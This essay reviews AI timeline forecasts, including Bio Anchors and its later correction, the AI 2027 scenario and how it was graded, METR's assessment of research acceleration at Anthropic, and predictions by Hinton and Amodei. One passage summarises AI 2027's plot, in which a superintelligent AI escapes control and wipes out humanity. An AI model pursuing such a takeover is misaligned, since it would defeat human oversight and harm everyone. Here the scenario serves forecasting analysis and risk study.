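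Alexander thinks most of the structure held up. AI did improve mainly because companies built giant data centers, and Cotra came close on both spending and prices. Better methods did act like a multiplier on computation, so it still made sense to measure "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently researchers use it. The odd anchors did little harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized system with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. Alexander isn't sure whether that was good design or luck.

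The large error was in algorithmic progress. In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's model, and in Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it, with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected better methods to make computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, but the measured figure was 3.0. Over five years that difference compounds to a factor of about 65. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had expected.

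Cotra's forecast of 3.6-fold total growth a year included 1.3-fold growth from algorithms, which leaves about 2.8-fold for physical computation. Physical computation actually grew 3.6-fold a year. If Cotra had used the correct figure for algorithms, 3.0, and changed nothing else, the forecast would have been 2.8 × 3.0, or about 8.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that one correction closes about three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth.

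Alexander puts the distance to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant yearly growth factor $g$, covering that distance takes $12/\log_{10} g$ years. Counting from 2020 gives these dates.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates that Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13.1 | 2033 |
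| Physical computation corrected too | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |

This calculation is much cruder than either model. Cotra assumed growth would slow once spending neared its ceiling, which is a large part of why her date was later than 2042. But the calculation supports Alexander's remark that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current opinion.

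Crox's full recalculation gives 2030, but it uses the new numbers in Davidson's version of the model, which includes AI speeding up AI research. Alexander gives the original median as 2053 and Davidson's as 2043, so ten of the 23 years between 2053 and 2030 come from Davidson's addition and thirteen from the corrected rates. Rerunning Cotra's own model with the new numbers would presumably give a somewhat later date than 2030.

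Cotra's estimate of the rate proved badly wrong. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time because she suspected that progress toward transformative AI would be slower than progress on such a narrow, well-defined task. Later research found that progress in frontier AI was faster. Researchers had already made the easy gains on AlexNet's task, while frontier AI still had plenty left.

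Her adjustment was the smaller part of the problem. A 16-month halving time means methods improve about 1.7-fold a year. If she had used it unchanged, effective compute would have grown about 4.7-fold a year, and the same rough calculation would have given 2038, still six years later than 2032. The study was nearly the only evidence of its kind at the time, and she wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

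### What the critics had seen

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, attacked the report in 2021, arguing that estimates based on biology had never worked and never would. In his 2022 review, reproduced as *Bio Anchors*, Alexander has him predict that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another such estimate showing AGI to be 30 years away. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors themselves and also expected some new approach to make the whole calculation irrelevant, just as extra effort could not have produced an airplane before people knew how to build one.

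Crox found a different error. According to Alexander, no such new approach had appeared by 2026. The nearest candidate was the move around 2024 to letting models compute for longer before they answer, which he considers too small to count. A defender of Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that a 65-fold gain in efficiency over five years is exactly the kind of thing people miss when they reason from brains. But Cotra's framework already allowed for efficiency gains, and she put in the wrong number for them.

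Yudkowsky was right about the direction, though. He had argued that if the current methods would pay off only in the 2050s, people would look hard for better ones and probably find them sooner, so AGI would come before 2050 either way. Alexander thinks this was basically correct, even though the current methods sped up instead.

Three less famous critics came closer to the actual fault, which was the forecast of algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly argued that the model was a wrapper around Moore's law, the long trend of cheaper computation. Alexander rejects that claim, but Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, now of the safety organization Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. A commenter on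 Cotra's *Two-year update* asked whether she still assumed efficiency doubled only every 2.5 years, when newer data suggested every year, though even that rate would have been too slow.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses that people had raised, but defended the report on other grounds, as a way to set bounds on when AGI might arrive. The model was useful as a late bound, since anyone who accepted it could no longer treat AGI this century as far-fetched. It did worse as an early bound, because it gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving by the date Alexander takes to be the current median forecast.

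### A number against a hint

In December 2025, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that the foundation and its allies had held bad timelines, let those timelines control funding, and promoted them at the expense of saner views. He asked readers to prove him wrong, and many tried.

One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* doubted that Cotra's dates had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. As far as the commenter knew, Yudkowsky had never given an official forecast, but in 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. A child conceived that month would start kindergarten in September 2028, so a generous reading of the tweet puts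 his median in late 2028. The commenter guessed that Cotra would have said about 2056 for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy alone. The midpoint of those two dates is 2042, so if such an AI first appears after that, Cotra's forecast will have been closer, even though it is now widely called a mistake.

Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" can be better than saying a lot of wrong things. He wrote that he had told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on a direction for the error, her dates were too late. He granted that it was fair to ask a critic for a direction. Someone else in the thread objected to rewarding people who make only joking predictions over people who write 100-page reports. The reply was that working out what Yudkowsky had believed was neither a reward nor a punishment.

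Brier scores illustrate the imbalance. Suppose the bet implies a 50% chance by the start of 2030, and treat it and Cotra's 8% as forecasts of the same event. Cotra scores a very poor 0.85 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while Yudkowsky scores 0.25 either way. The comparison is loose, because the bet was about human extinction and the 8% was about affordable computation. But anyone can hold Cotra to the probability she published for each year, whereas holding Yudkowsky to 2028 depends on how one interprets a tweet.

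In his defense, a critic who sees that a premise is false has no duty to supply a better date, and a made-up one might do harm. The problem comes when he later claims credit for getting the direction right. Saying the date was too late was also a forecast, and he should lose credit for it if AGI arrives in the 2050s.

Other commenters disputed the comparison itself. Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that could raise the growth of the world economy about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. Many definitions of AGI require less, so comparing her 2050 with someone's date for AGI exaggerates the error. Commenters also compared her forecast with the alternatives. Cotra expected a $1 billion training run in 2025, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Hadshar put their inputs into Cotra's model and got a median of about 2090.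 The superforecasters had nevertheless expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra, though the question they answered covered only image recognition. In 2022, after technology shares fell, Cotra herself called the billion-dollar run a little less likely.

One commenter who defended the foundation thought most of its AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He noted that when the foundation ran a contest for essays challenging its views, all the prizes for critiques went to people arguing for later dates and lower risk.

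### Credit and blame

Alexander speaks warmly of the forecast, though he considers it off by twenty years. He thinks the structure of Cotra's model gives a plausible date once one or two numbers are corrected, and he takes this as evidence against people who call all such forecasting worthless. He isn't a neutral judge, since he helped write AI 2027, which also depends on extrapolating trends in AI. But the correction is arithmetic that anyone can repeat, and it was possible only because Cotra had published her inputs.

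Cotra's openness also gave her some protection. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), she warned of possible errors and asked people not to share the key graphs on social media. She released the spreadsheets, and a folder of public reviews later included a critical one by the economist David Roodman, described in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Nostalgebraist said he wished more people would admit, as she had, which parts of their work they had barely researched. Commenters thanked her for the 2022 revision, and some found it persuasive.

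They didn't excuse everything. Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, and the admission doesn't answer that. Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for uncertain rates. Alexander agrees that using ranges might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress, and would have given an early date more probability. Yudkowsky blamed the foundation more than Cotra, on the principle that an institution that picks and pays someone to have an opinion should answer for the result.

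## AI 2027: one scenario, opposite verdicts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known AI scenario. It describes month by month how AI might develop from mid-2025 until it surpasses humanity. Verdicts on it have differed widely. In January 2026 newspapers reported that the lead author was pushing back the predicted date for the end of the world. In November 2026 one writer thought events were running months ahead of the scenario, while another thought it had overstated what AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

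### A story set in the most likely year

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented company that stands in for whichever real one is ahead. In mid-2025 AI companies are selling clumsy "agents", systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenBrain then concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, so that each model helps to build the next. During 2027 it goes from automating all its programming to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In one ending, people slow down and keep control. In the other, they keep racing, and the AI wipes out humanity in 2030.

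Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. He and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out how events might go, and on comments from more than 100 people. They said they were aiming for accuracy, but called the task impossible and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war in 2027. They wrote the scenario anyway because concrete predictions would let people check years later who had been right, and they planned prizes for the best rival scenarios.

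AI 2027 is set in the year its writers thought most likely, but their medians were later. According to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, in April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work. The scenario Lifland co-wrote therefore ran about four years ahead of his own median.

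People took the scenario seriously partly because of an earlier one. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published a rougher account of the years to 2026. He predicted that models would reason step by step in writing, that companies would spend more computation on each answer, that governments would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips, and that training runs would cost $100 million. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the 2021 scenario got many things wrong but call it surprisingly successful overall. It's easy to pick the correct predictions out of a long list afterwards, but the one about export controls is harder to attribute to following trends, because it concerned a political decision.

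### The models and the title

Two statistical models supported the dates by estimating when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply. One gave a median of 2027 and the other 2028. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique arguing that neither model had much basis in theory or data.

One of titotal's objections takes only a little algebra. The simpler model extended METR's trend in the length of task that AI can complete, and it allowed for each doubling to take less time than the one before. Suppose each takes 10% less. If the first takes $T$ months, then all the doublings that will ever happen take

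$$T+0.9T+0.9^2T+\dots=\frac{T}{1-0.9}=10T.$$

With a first doubling of five months, AI can do tasks of any length within 50 months. AI that begins with one-second tasks reaches this limit on the same date as AI that begins with one-hour tasks. Choosing a curve of this shape therefore determines most of the answer before anyone enters data about current AI. An argument for the shape is that a person who can manage a two-year project can usually manage a four-year one, so at some point extra length should stop being an obstacle. But that argument doesn't establish how soon that point comes, which the forecast depends on.

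The critique also identified a graph that did not match the authors' model. The authors corrected their work, and in July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. He cited the corrections and "downlift", apparently a reference to a METR trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools.

The critique undermined the models more than it did Lifland's own forecast. His median for the superhuman coder had been 2030, two or three years later than the models gave, because he had allowed for the chance that they were mistaken or missing something. Readers who saw only the models and the graph did not see this adjustment.

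In November 2025 Kokotajlo, the lead author, publicly agreed that events were moving somewhat slower than the scenario and gave his date as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". He seemed to be abandoning the forecast to anyone who had taken the title as the forecast, and critics also said the title had been misleading from the start. On 22 November the authors added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians had been "somewhat longer".

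The critics had a point, because the introduction calls the scenario the authors' "best guess", and someone who reads those words under a title containing a year will probably take the year as the prediction. The introduction also describes the story as one of many possible futures, but fewer people read introductions than titles. In the authors' defense, 2027 was also Kokotajlo's median for most of the time he worked on the project. He moved it to 2028 only in February 2025, two months before publication.

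### The January headlines

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model of AI timelines, with a website where visitors could change the inputs. The press noticed that the dates were later. The Guardian reported in a headline that a leading expert had pushed back the date for the "possible destruction of humanity". Inc reported that an expert who "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" was changing his timeline, although humanity survives until 2030 even in the scenario's darker ending.

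The AI Futures Project replied with a list of three kinds of error:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident of reaching some AI milestone in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old most likely year with a date the new model produces when every input is at its median. That date is not a mode, and it can also differ a lot from the median the model gives when it runs many times with varied inputs. The Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
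- The same four newspapers had treated the dates on the website as Kokotajlo's, although the default display used Lifland's inputs.

The medians themselves, which the project published in reply, had moved as follows.

| Median for AGI | April 2025 | July–August 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | end of 2029 | 2030 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | start of 2035 |

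If "2028" means mid-2028, as the project assumes, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. A reader who compared the 2027 in the title with Lifland's 2035 and took both for Kokotajlo's view would see an eight-year delay.

The newspapers were still right that the forecast had changed. A median date moves later if time passes and nothing happens, but Kokotajlo's moved further than that would explain. His median put AGI a little over three years away in April 2025 and almost five years away nine months later. The newspapers missed why Lifland's forecast had changed. His revisions came mostly from repairs to the old model and early results from the new one, so they are evidence about the quality of the April forecast at least as much as about the speed of AI.

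The delay of three or four years is small compared with Kokotajlo's earlier revision, which brought the date forward by more than four decades. His median was about 2070 in 2018, based on a rough conversion of his answer on Metaculus, and 2027 by the end of 2022. Only the delay was reported in the news as a change of mind about the end of humanity.

The project accepted some of the blame, admitting that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It also changed the website to display Kokotajlo's inputs. One reader suggested in a comment that forecasters settle on consistent words for degrees of probability, though this probably would not have prevented misleading headlines.

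### The authors mark their own work

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, the leading company was worth $300 billion at publication, and the scenario predicted that it would reach $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so by simple division the pace was about a third.

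The overall grade was about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario would take about 18.5 months. In the scenario, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or December 2027 to June 2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, and after adjusting for that they get mid-2028 to mid-2030.

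The grade depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged within categories and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The dates below come from the same simple division as above.

| Way of averaging | Pace | Length of a scenario year | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | 20.7 months | April 2028 | end of 2029 |
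| Headline grade | 65% | 18.5 months | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of 15 predictions | 75% | 16 months | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of 15 predictions | 84% | 14.3 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would need to average only 53% to produce the overall mean of 75%. The authors give computing power less weight because they mainly want to know how much capability a given amount of it produces. That weighting seems right for measuring the pace of AI itself, and it also gives the forecast a lower grade.

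On METR's measure of the coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph that the authors originally shared. That graph contained an error, and against a correctly drawn curve from the same April 2025 model, progress ran at 1.04 times the predicted pace. The authors report both numbers. The higher one is the better test of the model, but anyone who had saved the graph in April 2025 to check it later would have found that it clearly overestimated progress. The correct curve was also chosen to be typical of the model runs that produce a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario requires, so it gives little indication of the model's most likely outcome.

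Other items were behind the forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software faults, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so the improvement was less than a fifth of what was predicted. AI was also speeding up software research less than predicted, mostly because the authors had lowered their starting estimate. By the end of 2025, they thought AI was helping about as much as they had originally believed it was at the start of the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion.

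Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians already implied a pace below 100% of the scenario's, so a grade of 65% is less of a miss than it sounds. Suppose AGI arrives in the second half of 2027 in the scenario, 27 to 33 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 was 39 months away, which implies a pace of roughly 70% to 85%. Lifland's median of mid-2031 was 75 months away, which implies about 36% to 44%. By this rough estimate, 2025 went a bit slower than Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected, even though both moved their dates later.

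The multiplier also has a limitation whichever average is used. It measures only how fast the scenario is unfolding and assumes that events come in the right order, so it can't account for an event that never happens or one that the authors didn't foresee. For these they relied on written comments, which are less precise. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, though they admitted that one had already come true when they published. They also noted that the scenario overstated OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, which was supposed to be three to nine months but which they estimated at no more than two.

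### Whether anyone else agreed with the grade

People who grade their own forecasts choose which predictions count and how to read the vague ones. The authors published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction, disclosed the error in their graph, and used the lowest set of averages for the headline, so it would be hard to accuse them of inflating the mark. Their qualitative review is weaker, and readers disputed some of its judgments. One commenter asked how the authors could assess the gap between the leading company and the rest without naming the leader. The prediction that companies would update models "frequently" earned a B or B-minus, since nobody had said how often that was.

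No outsider seems to have graded the whole list. The best independent comparison may be with the AI Digest's respondents, who made their forecasts at about the same time. Like AI 2027, they overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, but they badly underestimated the leading companies' revenue, whereas the scenario was close on OpenAI's. AI 2027 was therefore not unusually bullish about that benchmark, and it showed a better understanding of the business than most forecasts.

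The group later raised its overall grade to 75%, and then to a range of 70% to 90%. At that pace, one year of the scenario takes 13 to 17 months in reality. By the autumn of 2026, people were arguing about whether actual progress had moved ahead of the scenario.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

The plot of AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined whether this was happening at the company that makes Claude. The assessment followed eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

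METR relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

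METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

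The staff claimed far more. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, users of the best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. The answers came from quick Slack polls, and a person who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, concluded that a doubling was "several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline". AI 2027 projected that AI would be multiplying the speed of software research by 1.9 at the end of 2026, and METR found about a twofold acceleration by October. Nine months earlier, the scenario's authors had marked this item as behind schedule.

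The scenario's 1.9, though, applies only to research on better methods, while METR's figure covers all progress in capabilities, including from added computation. The growth rates that Crox used to correct Bio Anchors allow a rough comparison. Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year and better methods contributed another 3.0-fold, so methods supplied a little under half of the total on a logarithmic scale. If computation kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve about three times as fast to double the total. If AI accounted for only 80% of the increase, the factor would still be about 2.7, well above the scenario's 1.9. These rates describe the field and not Anthropic, but the comparison supports Mowshowitz's reading.

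Several close observers had expected a smaller speedup. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's safety policy as showing that the company had already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR was more guarded about the mid-July models. It agreed with Anthropic that their catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. METR also found that the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research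 group says*.

The assessment's main weakness is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are believable, but they also suit a company that was about to sell shares to the public. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

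The parts that anyone can read also have limits. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team also disagreed among themselves. Much of the case depends on models that nobody outside the company can test, and a reader who has only the public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos.

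### What AI finishes at work

That November, the technologist and writer Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite verdict in *The Real World vs the Graphs* by looking at other companies. OpenAI had published figures in September on how often its AI succeeded at real research tasks of different lengths, and expanded them in November. Google had released a similar chart for one period. Naam used these to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, and got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

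The OpenAI figure is generous because Naam raised it to allow for tasks that researchers had described badly or that nobody could have solved, and for faults in the tools the AI was using. Even so, the benchmarks implied tasks of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which was 33 times too high, and roughly six hours for Google, which was 41 times too high. Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 forecast was more than 100 times too high.

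Some of that last gap could depend on which AI 2027 curve one uses. Naam describes a chart on which AI would by now be doing tasks that take people months. The central curve the authors used in their self-grade reaches only about three working weeks by the end of 2026. But three working weeks is 120 hours, 450 times as long as 16 minutes, so the forecast is still far off on this measure.

A better defense concerns how people time the tasks. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Workplace figures presumably reflect people who know their own work. If the full factor of ten applies, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. AI 2027 warned that benchmark times and real ones might differ a lot, as Naam acknowledges. He thinks the remaining difference comes from the kind of task. A benchmark needs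 tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and much of real research isn't like that.

The size of the gap matters less than whether it is closing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real-world task lengths doubled every four months, they would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that they are growing far more slowly. He finds that task lengths at OpenAI grew much less between June and October than either the scenario or the METR trend would predict. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, especially since OpenAI changed its method between the two releases.

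Naam thinks the forecasts were wrong by a factor of a hundred, but he does not blame the forecasters. He says everybody was building models without real-world data, and that in many cases their predictions have been "stunningly accurate". He excuses them on the condition that they change their views now that such data exist. He is harsher about Anthropic, whose redactions he calls irresponsible.

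### Two measures of the same year

| | METR's assessment | Naam's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google |
| What it measures | How fast benchmark scores are rising | How long a real task AI finishes 80% of the time |
| Role of AI | Mostly helping researchers | Finishing tasks itself |
| AI 2027 by comparison | Months too slow, as Mowshowitz reads it | More than 100 times too optimistic |

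Both findings can be true. METR was told that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, and an assistant can be useful without being reliable. Suppose a researcher gives a four-hour job to an AI that succeeds only 40% of the time. Checking the result takes her half an hour, and if it is wrong she does the job herself. On average she spends 0.5 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.9 hours, so she works about 1.4 times as fast as she would alone. Yet four hours is far longer than the tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time.

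They do disagree about the cause of the acceleration. Naam says that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR's finding excludes only one such input, the growth of training computation. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 but thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Most of the evidence that might settle the disagreement is in the redacted part of the report.

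The coming year will be a harder test than the last one, because AI 2027 has AI taking over programming from people by March 2027. A faster rise in benchmark scores won't be enough, since an AI that replaces programmers has to finish long jobs unaided, which is much closer to what Naam measures. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that builds its own successors less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, whose own extrapolation has Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. If Naam's slow trend continues instead, progress will fall behind the scenario just when the scenario has it speeding up. That delay would be much weaker evidence against the forecast if the companies had slowed down on purpose by then.

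## Dated claims by Hinton, company heads and sceptics

AI 2027 came with a spreadsheet of numerical predictions. Most famous claims about AI, however, are a sentence or two spoken on stage, and people can argue for years about what the speaker meant.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. According to an early record by Data Skeptic, a machine learning podcast, he also said "it might be ten years", a qualification that people usually leave out. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that Hinton was extraordinarily confident and that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with him objected.

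The remark combined a forecast about AI, an implied forecast about jobs, and a piece of advice. The jobs forecast was badly wrong. AI Forecast Ledger cites figures showing that the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The Mayo Clinic went from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to more than 400, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, and hospitals still couldn't find enough of them.

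The forecast about AI is harder to grade. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that a year after Hinton spoke, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to get through a day's work. Counting radiologists doesn't show whether AI reads scans better than they do, because Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Their jobs could survive even if AI outperformed all of them.

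AI Forecast Ledger and Boys Who Cried AI, an unsigned archive of AI predictions, both judge Hinton's claim about radiologists by employment and set the deadline at 2021. Both leave out his ten-year figure when quoting him. A commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* included it, and took the claim to mean that deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from legal requirements, by November 2026. That date has also passed. The longer deadline makes Hinton's claim less reckless, but the claim was still wrong.

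Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes about a third of their time. If AI took over all of it at no cost, the same number of scans would need a third fewer radiologists, and scans would have to grow by half to keep everyone employed. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, while AI had taken over only a little of the reading. Gans concludes that the survival of radiologists' jobs should make people more confident that AI won't displace workers. That seems too strong, because radiologists haven't yet faced an AI that can read every kind of scan.

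AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was harder on himself in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he called it "a bad prediction" and said he had been "way early". He said he hadn't foreseen that cheaper readings would lead hospitals to do more scans. He also said his idea of the profession had come from one former student, who didn't particularly like people and had found a job reading scans all day.

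Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all medical scans eventually. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports his estimate that he misjudged the timeline by about a factor of three. That would stretch his five-year forecast to fifteen years and move the date from 2021 to 2031.

Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have done harm. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and training takes at least five years. If they had stopped taking trainees after Hinton spoke, they would have lost five classes of new radiologists by now. That is up to about 6,000 people, a sixth of the 2023 workforce, in a field that already has a shortage. Gans distinguishes between how well AI would read images, which was within Hinton's expertise, and how many radiologists to train, which was not. Gans and his co-authors had looked into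 what radiologists do before they wrote *Prediction Machines*, and they listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term.

None of this did much harm to Hinton's general reputation. He won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, and a photograph in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) shows him in September 2026 after addressing a briefing for US senators. He is less popular among doctors. A trainee physician writing in The New Republic in the month of the prize said the prediction had made Hinton notorious in the trainee's field.

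People also use the miss against Hinton's other warnings. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) argues that if he could be so wrong about a field next to his own, politicians should not regulate AI based on even weaker guesses. The argument has some force against predictions about jobs, but much less against his warnings about AI itself, because his main mistake in 2016 was about hospitals.

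### Ninety percent of which code

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made his best-known forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). According to Business Insider's report, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he expected AI to be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months. He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

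He didn't say whose code he meant, and Business Insider took him to mean software in general. In October 2025 he defended the forecast on narrower grounds. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes him saying it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. The article limits the claim to most teams at Anthropic.

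The forecast is doubtful even if it was only about Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adopts that charitable reading and concludes that the forecast had still not come true. Redwood guessed that autumn that AI wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, meaning added to the company's shared code, and a larger share of the scripts that people use once and throw away. AI's share would therefore be higher in a count of all code than in a count of merged code, which leaves out most of those scripts.

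| What "90% of the code" could mean | Verdict for autumn 2025 |
|---|---|
| All software everywhere | False |
| Code from most teams at Anthropic, scripts included | True according to Amodei |
| Code that Anthropic adds to its shared codebase | Probably false; AI's share was more likely a majority below 90% |
| Nine tenths of the work of making software | False |

The last reading matters most to anyone worried about programmers' jobs. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a programmer's day, and AI does 90% of it without taking any of her time. Her work then takes 27% less time, so she is about 1.4 times as fast. Some Anthropic employees reported a similar gain in the autumn of 2025, saying that Claude sped them up by 20% to 40%, but Amodei said in October that teams were roughly ten times as productive.

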